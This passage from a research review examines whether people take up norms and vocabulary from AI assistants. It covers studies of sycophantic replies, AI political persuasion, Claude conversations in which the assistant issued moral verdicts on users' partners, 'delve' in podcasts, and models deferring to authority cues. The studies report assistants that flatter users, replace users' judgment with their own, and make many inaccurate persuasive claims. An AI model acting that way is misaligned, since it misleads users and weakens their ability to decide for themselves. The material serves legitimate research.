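| Imagined dispute, with replies attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

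Because every reply took a side, these figures combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Some participants may have become surer because the AI supported them, and others less sure because it didn't. A neutral reply for comparison was hard to find because readers often took neutral replies as support.

The second experiment in the table directly tested the source label. Everyone read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. The label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. However, participants trusted the supposed human more, thought the reply was better and were more likely to want advice from the same source again. The largest difference was in moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity. As in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment, people respected the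 human more, but this did not increase the advice's influence on them.

One result suggests that respect for the adviser plays a role, since participants who thought it was objective were more strongly affected by whether it took their side. But the researchers did not control who saw it as objective, and someone may call a reply objective because they like its conclusion. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

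Flattery also works against the spread of norms, because the assistant endorses the view the user already holds. Suppose two cousins rate the strength of the duty to attend family weddings at 30 and 70 out of 100, and each moves a fifth of the way towards whatever rating the assistant gives them. If it tells both of them 80, they end up at 40 and 72. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32 and their average rises from 50 to 56, so they are closer to sharing a stricter norm. If it flatters them with stronger versions of their own views, say 10 and 90, they end up at 26 and 74. The gap grows to 48 and the average stays at 50.

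Flattery might still spread one norm, that a dispute is mainly about one's own needs. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If millions of users get replies like that, they could come to share this norm even while disagreeing about who owes what to whom.

Flattery could also make an assistant more respected, since participants who received flattering replies trusted the AI more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. If an assistant gained prestige by agreeing with people, that prestige would be little evidence of good judgment.

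### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the preprint of a study that appeared in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which position to argue for, measured participants' agreement with it on a 100-point scale, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

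A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

- **Facts and evidence.** Telling a model to concentrate on information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction.
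- **Further training.** In one method, a separate model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose developers had released them for others to modify.
- **Size.** Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Personal details.** Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

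The successful methods all produced more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among models that their developers had post-trained.

The models also made more mistakes when they made more claims. In the conversations designed to be as persuasive as possible, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. Across the whole study, they averaged fewer than six claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

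These results can be explained without prestige. People were talking to an AI in every version, so respect for AI in general can't explain why some versions were more persuasive than others, though it could have contributed to the effect they all shared. A chatbot that produces 20 facts in a few minutes may also seem knowledgeable, in which case the number of claims would be a first-order cue of prestige as well as a measure of how much argument people received.

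In the same month, Nature published a related study, Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the one that favoured her (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). In a Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai noted that chatbots' factual claims were not always accurate, especially when they supported right-wing positions. Prestige seems an unlikely explanation for the Trump supporters' movement, since they presumably had little respect for a chatbot arguing for Harris, but the study did not test this.

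### Persuasion by an unnamed partner

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which people discussed British policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

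| Persuader | Movement towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

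Making the AI's replies shorter and slower was more effective. They normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

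Special respect for AI doesn't seem to have added much to its persuasiveness. If participants had such respect, slowing the AI down could have made it less persuasive by hiding what it was. They might have guessed that a partner who wrote 300 words in an instant was an AI, and they rated the slower version as more human. But the number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive, and once the researchers took that number into account, AI and human persuaders did not differ significantly.

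The reason the number of claims matters is less certain. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it. This would resemble prestige because people would be responding to a cue instead of the argument's merits, but the cue would concern the case more than the standing of the person making it. Participants were poor at judging the claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the number of false claims a partner made had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had made things up.

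Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could change what people did. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, and talking to a canvasser increased them by 7 pence.

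Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In Henrich and colleagues' model of cooperation, a leader spreads a norm only if followers keep the behaviour and pass it on, but most of these participants did not even keep their new opinion.

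All the persuaders were strangers, and the researchers warn that the AI might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts.

### Slanted answers and biased writing assistants

An assistant given a political slant or a set of values can change people's views even if no one has told it to persuade them. In a University of Washington study, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discussed political topics with versions of ChatGPT, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. The researchers secretly added instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to some participants' messages, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. They chose obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage), so that few participants would already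 have firm opinions. Talking to a slanted version had a significant effect on participants' opinions.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's framing alone could change people's decisions. In the study, 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending while talking to a chatbot that was either neutral or framed the issue in terms of particular values. Those who talked to a value-framed chatbot made significantly different budget choices from those who talked to the neutral one.

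In both studies, researchers compared versions of a chatbot with different slants, so the slant is enough to explain the difference. The results may still be relevant to moral advice on unfamiliar questions, such as the one about a dead relative's voice messages.

The prestige explanation is harder to apply to writing assistants, because people use them to express their own views and may not think of them as advisers. The software suggests words or sentences as someone types, which the writer can accept or ignore. Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied biased suggestions in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). According to Teng and colleagues, users' attitudes shifted even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

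If the influence came from people's respect for the software, a warning that it was biased should have weakened that influence. The influence may instead come from exposure, with people persuading themselves by writing a sentence they would not have thought of, or becoming more familiar with one side's arguments. But a warning may also fail to reduce people's respect for the software, so the result doesn't completely rule out prestige. It does suggest that telling people about an assistant's bias is not enough to protect them from it.

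### Assistants left at their defaults

The best evidence on assistants that nobody has told to persuade or take a side comes from an experiment on history by Shu, Karell and colleagues (PNAS Nexus, 2026). *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment. In it, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the representation of ethnic minorities. Some read the Wikipedia entries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which had been given either a neutral request or an instruction to take a liberal or conservative angle. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in tone, framing and emphasis.

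Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Their answers averaged 3.47 after they read Wikipedia and 3.57 after they read GPT-4o's neutral summaries. The liberal versions moved readers of all political leanings in a liberal direction, while the conservative versions mainly moved people who were already conservative.

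A difference of 0.10 on this scale equals about 2.5 points out of 100. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote to persuade people moved them about 7 points. The comparison is rough, because the history experiment compared two texts on the same subject, while the persuasion study compared people who had read a message with people who hadn't. Still, the assistant's influence looks much smaller by default than when someone tells it to persuade.

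Prestige isn't needed to explain the history result either. The Wikipedia and GPT-4o texts differed in wording as well as source, so wording could account for the whole difference in their effects. Wording did matter among the slanted versions, which had different effects even though GPT-4o wrote them all.

Karell, one of the study's authors, thinks the effect appeared partly because the events were unfamiliar, and that it probably would not have appeared for something like the September 11 attacks. Most people already have views about family weddings, so an assistant's default emphasis may have little effect on them. Karell also suggests that small effects might accumulate as people keep consulting a chatbot. Because the effects of single political conversations faded so much within months, accumulation would probably require people to hear the same emphasis again before the last effect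 wore off. That might well happen to people who use one assistant every day, whether or not they respect it.

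## What assistants in use tell people, and what people take up

Developers now instruct assistants to leave moral decisions to their users, but records of real conversations show that some users ask for moral verdicts and get them. It is much harder to tell whether those users adopt the standards behind the verdicts. The best evidence that people pick anything up from assistants in daily life is about words such as "delve", and it can be explained without prestige.

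### What developers tell assistants to do

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, the company has reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI explains one of them, facilitating human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that another, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. An assistant that did both would help the woman with the wedding invitation make up her own mind, while taking account of what families usually expect.

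In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may mention consequences the person has overlooked, or suggest that they might regret their choice. But it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

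This guidance is less strict than OpenAI's rules on severe harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out "red-line" principles on matters such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz says the company has left those principles unchanged. The new guidance on agency is a default, and users can override many of the Spec's defaults, so someone who insists on a verdict may well get one. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

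Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec because the constitution emphasises character more than rules. The constitution also addresses scale more directly. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic warned that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern is about how many people are exposed to Claude's views, and it applies whether or not they see Claude as prestigious.

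An assistant told not to steer people still isn't neutral, because it has to choose which considerations to raise, and it may raise the same ones with everybody. Encouraging people to decide for themselves also favours a view of family duty that an aunt who thinks weddings are compulsory would reject. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that more people could "help shape", but for now the company writes the Spec.

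Assistants also don't always behave as their developers intend. The sycophancy study suggests that assistants often reassure people instead of helping them think. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a cause in training. Developers often use a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, to decide which answers to reinforce. The researchers had Claude write 360 conversations designed to draw an assistant into taking over a user's judgment. They generated up to 32 replies to each and selected the one that a preference model scored highest.

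Using the preference model did not reduce the share of replies that took over the user's judgment, and did not increase it much. Training an assistant to give answers people like therefore doesn't reliably teach it to leave moral decisions to them. But the conversations were artificial, and models are also trained on principles the developers have written, so the test does not show how often a finished assistant breaks the rules.

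### Moral verdicts in real conversations

The main part of Sharma and colleagues' study covers 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used software instead of reading the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

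One of the ratings measured how far users handed their moral judgment to the assistant:

| Rating | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify their own values |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the decision |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks, and the assistant becomes the judge of right and wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |

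Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe, or about one in 190. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have more than 500,000 of them daily that were moderate or severe.

This does not estimate how often people ask for moral advice. A single question about a cousin's wedding would probably be rated mild, or none if the assistant helped the woman asking to think it through. Such questions could spread a norm without anyone becoming dependent on an assistant, and they are probably far more common than the cases in the closer analysis.

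Sharma and colleagues found that risks to users varied widely with the subject of the conversation. The risks were that users would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or let the assistant make personal decisions for them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of these, compared with about 5% on society and culture, 5% on health, and under 1% on software. Since software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, the average across the whole site is well below the rate for personal matters.

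When the assistant acted as a moral judge, it most often judged someone's character. It called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users to leave or block them, and said what people deserved. Most verdicts were about people in the user's life, and others were about the user's own conduct or whether a relationship could work. Nearly all users in these conversations had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "did I handle it correctly", and they rarely disagreed with the answer.

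The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever the human chose anything except "severe". Sharma and colleagues also found that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

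### Whether users accepted the verdicts

Users seem to have liked these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was because people were relying on Claude more, revealing more about themselves, or rating different kinds of conversation.

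Some users acted on what the assistant told them. According to one summary, users ended relationships based on its moral judgments. Another describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many quickly regretted it, including one who said, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of the assistant leading a user to make a moral judgment against their own values. They warn that there may still have been some, because their method depended on users returning to the same conversation and expressing regret. The method is also limited for studying norms, because a user who has fully adopted the assistant's standard has nothing to regret, so a search for regret will mostly find people who have rejected the standard.

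The logs also have no comparison group. A woman who leaves her partner after Claude calls him manipulative might have left anyway, or left sooner if her sister had said the same thing. Experiments have shown that assistants can shift moral judgments, but we can't use them to work out what these users would have done without the assistant.

### Users who treat the assistant as an authority

Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who placed the assistant's judgment above their own, for example by telling it "you know better than me". This is the closest the study comes to measuring prestige. They analysed 539 conversations with moderate or severe signs of this deference, or about one in 2,800. Most often, users treated the assistant as an expert, mentor or adviser, which fits the definition of prestige well.

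Other cases are poor examples of prestige. Some users called the assistant "Master" and themselves its servant, often in role-play, which imitates dominance more than the respect people give a skilled hunter. In the second most common pattern, users demanded that the assistant defer to them, and the software had flagged these conversations by mistake. The number of users in this sample who treated Claude as a respected adviser was therefore well below 539. But counting only open declarations of respect will miss a lot of ordinary trust, because most people don't tell a doctor they respect them when asking about a rash.

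The more a user treated the assistant as an authority, the more likely the conversation was to carry one of the three risks. Among conversations that carried a risk, signs of actual harm were also more common when users deferred more. Prestige would produce this pattern, but so would the method of measurement, because the same model rated both deference and risk from the same conversation, and their definitions overlap. For example, "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of severely handing over moral judgment, but it also declares the assistant's authority. Users' respect may also result from the assistant's answers, since flattering answers make people trust an assistant more.

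### ChatGPT's words in podcasts

Changes in moral standards are hard to trace to their source, but some words are distinctive enough to trace. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined whether words typical of ChatGPT had entered people's conversation. They chose speech because a writer can paste in text containing "delve" without adopting the word. A July 2026 version of the paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes (737,083 hours) up to April of that year.

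To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers first asked early GPT models to improve scientific abstracts written by people, then compared the words in the two versions. "Delve" stood out most. After GPT-3.5-turbo edited a set of abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word were about 380 times as high as before.

They then needed to know how often podcast guests would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Comparing the months before and after the release in November 2022 isn't enough, because the word might have been gaining popularity anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison word out of real ones:

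1. They took words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and removed the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", since people might swap one for another.
2. From the rest, they picked the 100 whose popularity had moved most like that of "delve" over the six years before the release.
3. They calculated the weighted average of these words that best matched "delve" in those six years. The largest weights went to "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%).
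4. They followed the same average after the release and measured how far "delve" departed from it.

Comparison words such as "Mars" can be unrelated in meaning to "delve", because they only need to share its past ups and downs. In a simplified example, "delve" appears in 2% of episodes before the release, and the average for the comparison words is also 2%. A year later, the average has risen to 2.1% and "delve" to 3%. The estimated effect is an increase of about 43% (3 divided by 2.1), while a plain before-and-after comparison would give 50%.

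To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. None departed from its average as sharply as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts. By luck alone, "delve" would show the largest departure among the 101 words about 1% of the time.

The table shows how use of "delve" compared with its estimated baseline, with 95% intervals in brackets.

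| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The evidence for a rise is strong only in science and technology podcasts. In the sample covering all subjects, the increase was small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that English speakers in general had taken up the word.

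Words other than "delve" were also affected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues found no similar rise when they repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release date. The words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

This makes it likely that ChatGPT caused the change, but some speakers may have picked up the words indirectly, from articles written with ChatGPT or from other podcasts. The pattern across subjects also doesn't settle whether prestige was involved. People on science and technology podcasts may have seen ChatGPT's writing more often than people on sports podcasts, admired it more, or both.

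### An experiment with cups and mugs

Yakura and colleagues tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. The 496 participants played a game in which a chatbot described a picture and they picked it out from among six. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" instead of "cup" or "repair" instead of "fix", and never to switch to the participant's word. After each of the 12 rounds, participants described the picture aloud.

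They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot.

| Stage | Used or chose the chatbot's word | Used or chose the other word |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Choosing between the two words | 63% | 37% |

(The first two rows don't add up to 100% because participants could use both words or neither.)

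The researchers randomly assigned the word each participant would meet, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants, or 3%, noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. But the test came minutes after the game, and participants were describing the pictures for an imagined future player, so some may have kept to words that had already worked.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that participants copied the chatbot because they respected it. No group played with a human partner, and the researchers describe the effect as similar in size to those found when people talk to each other. They also chose pairs of words that were equally familiar and similar in formality, so saying "mug" wouldn't make anyone seem cleverer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exposure can change people's vocabulary, but it can't show whether people adopt "delve" because it sounds impressive.

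### Why prestige may not matter for words

Yakura and colleagues doubt that prestige has much effect here. People choose words quickly and mostly without thinking, and meeting a word repeatedly makes it come to mind more easily. The usual checks on whom to copy, including a source's accuracy, expertise and prestige, may therefore hardly apply. A chatbot also presents material from countless writers in a single voice, which makes the original sources hard to judge.

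However, they also suggest, without having measured it, that people hear ChatGPT's word choices as articulate and authoritative, which makes a word like "delve" seem sophisticated. If so, people might be drawn to the word itself, which would be content bias, or to its association with a knowledgeable source, which would be closer to prestige bias. An experimenter could separate these by changing the source label on sentences that contain an unfamiliar word and seeing who used the word later.

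The researchers' simulation shows how far a word could spread without any prestige. It has 2,000 speakers with about six neighbours each, each of whom prefers one of two words for the same thing. At each step, a random speaker usually copies a random neighbour, but 0.5% of the time picks a word afresh, with a 10% chance of picking the favoured one. If the population is left alone, about 10% of speakers use the favoured word.

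The researchers then added a hub, a source that always uses the favoured word and counts as an extra neighbour for some of the speakers. The hub spread the word much further than a single ordinary speaker who also always used it, and the word reached speakers who had no direct contact with the hub.

A rough calculation from the same settings shows why. If the hub reaches a share f of the speakers, a speaker chosen at random copies it with a probability of about h = f/7, because it is one of about seven neighbours. With r as the probability of picking afresh (0.005), the share of speakers who end up using the favoured word is about

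(0.1r + h) / (r + h)

| Share of speakers the hub reaches | Share who end up using its word |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 21% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 77% |

The calculation ignores who is next to whom, so the simulation's results will differ somewhat. Still, it shows that a hub in contact with a tenth of the population could bring most of the population to its position, even though its contacts give it no more weight than they give a friend. This happens because the hub reaches many people and its position never changes.

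Adding prestige to the calculation shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. If the hub reaches 2% of speakers, and they are twice as likely to copy it as to copy any one friend, then h is 0.02 × 2/8, or 0.005, and about 55% of speakers end up using its word. A hub with no prestige that reaches 3.5% of speakers has the same h and therefore the same effect.

### Why "delve" fell out of favour

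Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. By then, newspapers and social media had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it because it could make them seem inauthentic, unskilled or too reliant on AI.

Speakers who avoided "delve" did not want to sound like ChatGPT, but they may still have trusted its advice about a wedding. People can hide what they copy from someone they respect, as when a student borrows a brilliant classmate's phrases but doesn't want to be caught. Avoiding the word could also reflect a loss of prestige, since people who had copied it from a source they admired would have reason to drop it once they stopped admiring the source.

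Exposure may also have fallen, because OpenAI's newer models used "delve" less. In edited abstracts, the odds ratio for the word dropped from about 380 with GPT-3.5-turbo to 100 with GPT-4-turbo, 40 with GPT-4o and 0.7 with GPT-5, which used it less than people did. Lower exposure can't easily explain the whole decline, because the current model still heavily overused "delve" when people began to say it less. Speakers also kept using "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", even though GPT-5 had stopped overusing most of ChatGPT's signature words. The reputation of "delve" therefore probably contributed to its decline.

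The figures below the baseline need more caution. Only the sample of all subjects shows a fairly clear drop, and that sample had no clear rise beforehand, so some of the people avoiding the word may never have taken it up. The comparison is also less reliable three years after the release than after 18 months, because the use of "arc", "dose" and the other words has had longer to change for unrelated reasons.

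A norm may be harder to avoid than a word. Listeners can recognise "delve" as typical of ChatGPT, but few would recognise the view that an early apology is enough to excuse missing a wedding. If hardly anyone notices that a chatbot keeps saying "mug", people may well not notice that it keeps recommending the same standard of family duty.

### From words to norms

People can also adopt a word much more easily than a norm, so a large effect on vocabulary is a poor guide to the size of any effect on norms. Saying "mug" requires no sacrifice and won't offend relatives, but someone who adopts a new standard of family duty may have to defend it to them.

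The process may also differ. Participants in the word experiment picked up the chatbot's vocabulary without noticing, whereas Claude's users asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong. People who ask for a verdict can consider its source and the reasons for it, so prestige has more chance to affect how they receive the answer than whether they say "cup" or "mug".

Moral vocabulary might link the two kinds of evidence. If assistants call people "toxic" or "narcissistic" more readily than human advisers do, researchers could use synthetic control to see whether those words have spread. But therapy and social media also popularised them, which would make the comparison harder than it was for "delve". Wider use of "toxic" also wouldn't prove that more people thought it right to leave a toxic partner. People's speech may also influence later models if developers train on it, which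 would make a word's origin even harder to trace.

A more direct approach would use the known dates on which developers update assistants. Suppose a new version of one assistant gives stricter advice about family weddings while its rivals stay the same. Researchers could survey users of all the assistants before and after the update, asking what they approve of and what they think their relatives approve of. If opinions shifted only among users of the updated assistant, its answers would be the likely cause.

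To look for an effect of prestige, the researchers would also have to ask users beforehand how much they respected the assistant, and record how many of its answers on the subject they read. If users who respected it more changed their views more after reading the same number of answers, prestige would become a more plausible explanation. It still wouldn't be certain, because these users may differ in other ways, such as how much the assistant has helped them in the past.

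## Experiments on whether language models defer to prestigious sources

Language models receive opinions attributed to a named source, for instance when a user pastes in a bishop's letter about family duty or the software fetches a newspaper column. Changing only the name often changes the model's answer. Some of this is reasonable, since a physician usually knows more medicine than a student, but models also respond to signs of status that are poor evidence of accuracy. Most of the experiments concern facts, but the few on moral questions suggest that an expert's name affects those answers too.

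### The same answer from a student or a physician

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added line in which someone endorses an answer, and they vary the endorser. This works better on models than on people because a model carries nothing over between separate runs, so researchers can ask it the same question with every endorser.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions on algebra, law and medicine from four datasets. Each question came in nine versions. One had no hint, and in the other eight a person of one of four ranks endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one, without giving reasons. The table shows how a small DeepSeek-R1 model did on one set of medical questions, of which it got 54.3% right without hints.

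| Who endorsed the answer | Change in accuracy when the endorsed answer was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The model followed the physician far more than the students, and a first-year student's endorsement of the right answer made the model less accurate. When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model became more confident, putting more of its probability on a single option.

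Mammen and colleagues found that higher-ranking endorsers generally had more influence across models and subjects. Oddly, Qwen-2.5-14B did better on the algebra questions with a wrong hint than with none, so the no-hint condition seems to have been a poor baseline for it. It still improved least when the wrong hint came from a professor.

The researchers also conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as others. However, their test doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped, because they measured the probability of each answer letter without letting the model write anything first.

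### Following a source and agreeing with a user

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words, then added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no more mistakes than before.

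In the five open models, the note had the least effect when worded as a hedged suggestion and the most when attributed to a "verified" source. But "verified" implies that someone has checked the source, so the models may have been responding more to a false report of accuracy than to prestige.

Kumar and Chopra tested whether following a source is another form of sycophancy by comparing the note with a line in which the user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The source influenced most models more than the user did. The researchers then looked inside some of the open models to see whether the two effects could be separated.

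As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The method has three steps:

1. Record the activations for many questions with the source's note and without it, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, which represents the typical change that the note makes.
2. Do the same for the user's claim, to get a second direction.
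3. Run the model again, remove the part of its activations that lies along one of the directions, and see how its answers change.

If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the removal is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h · v measures how far h extends along v. In a toy example with only two numbers, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Removing each direction affected the two kinds of agreement differently, as the table shows in percentage points. If sources and users influenced the model in the same way, both kinds should have fallen by similar amounts.

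| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The separation between the source and user directions is clear in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS. It is less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of the source direction from that of the model's general assistant persona.

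The user's line was also a little less certain than the source's, since the user was only "pretty sure". A second test avoided this problem by quoting the same claim each time and changing only the description of the speaker. Without changing the prompt, the researchers shifted the activations from the pattern for a source towards the pattern for a user. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how often three models followed the two speakers.

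Training a model not to flatter its user may therefore leave it just as likely to follow a mistaken source. Kumar and Chopra cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2% by removing a direction related to this tendency. They did not test whether the altered model still learned from correct sources.

### Institutions, popularity and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources and invented facts to avoid the associations that models have learned for real names such as the BBC. It showed 13 open models two conflicting records about a fictional person, place or event, such as two dates of birth, and measured how the probability of each answer changed when the records were attributed to named sources.

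The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also responded to second-order cues of prestige, favouring newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. First-order cues had less influence, as an academic title helped a person's claim only slightly.

Repetition could outweigh all of this. The researchers set one government record against two copies of a social media record, and arranged the copies in different ways:

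- When each copy came from a different user, the models' answers moved an average of 34 points towards the users' version.
- When a single copy named both users, the answers moved only 6 points.
- When both copies came from the same user, the answers moved 30 points.

The models responded to seeing the text twice, an effect of exposure rather than conformity. If they had been following the majority, attributing one copy to both users should have worked nearly as well as showing two copies. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. By analogy, an assistant might give more weight to a view of family duty that appears on several of the web pages it fetches than to a bishop's view that appears on one.

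### How much the source matters beside the content

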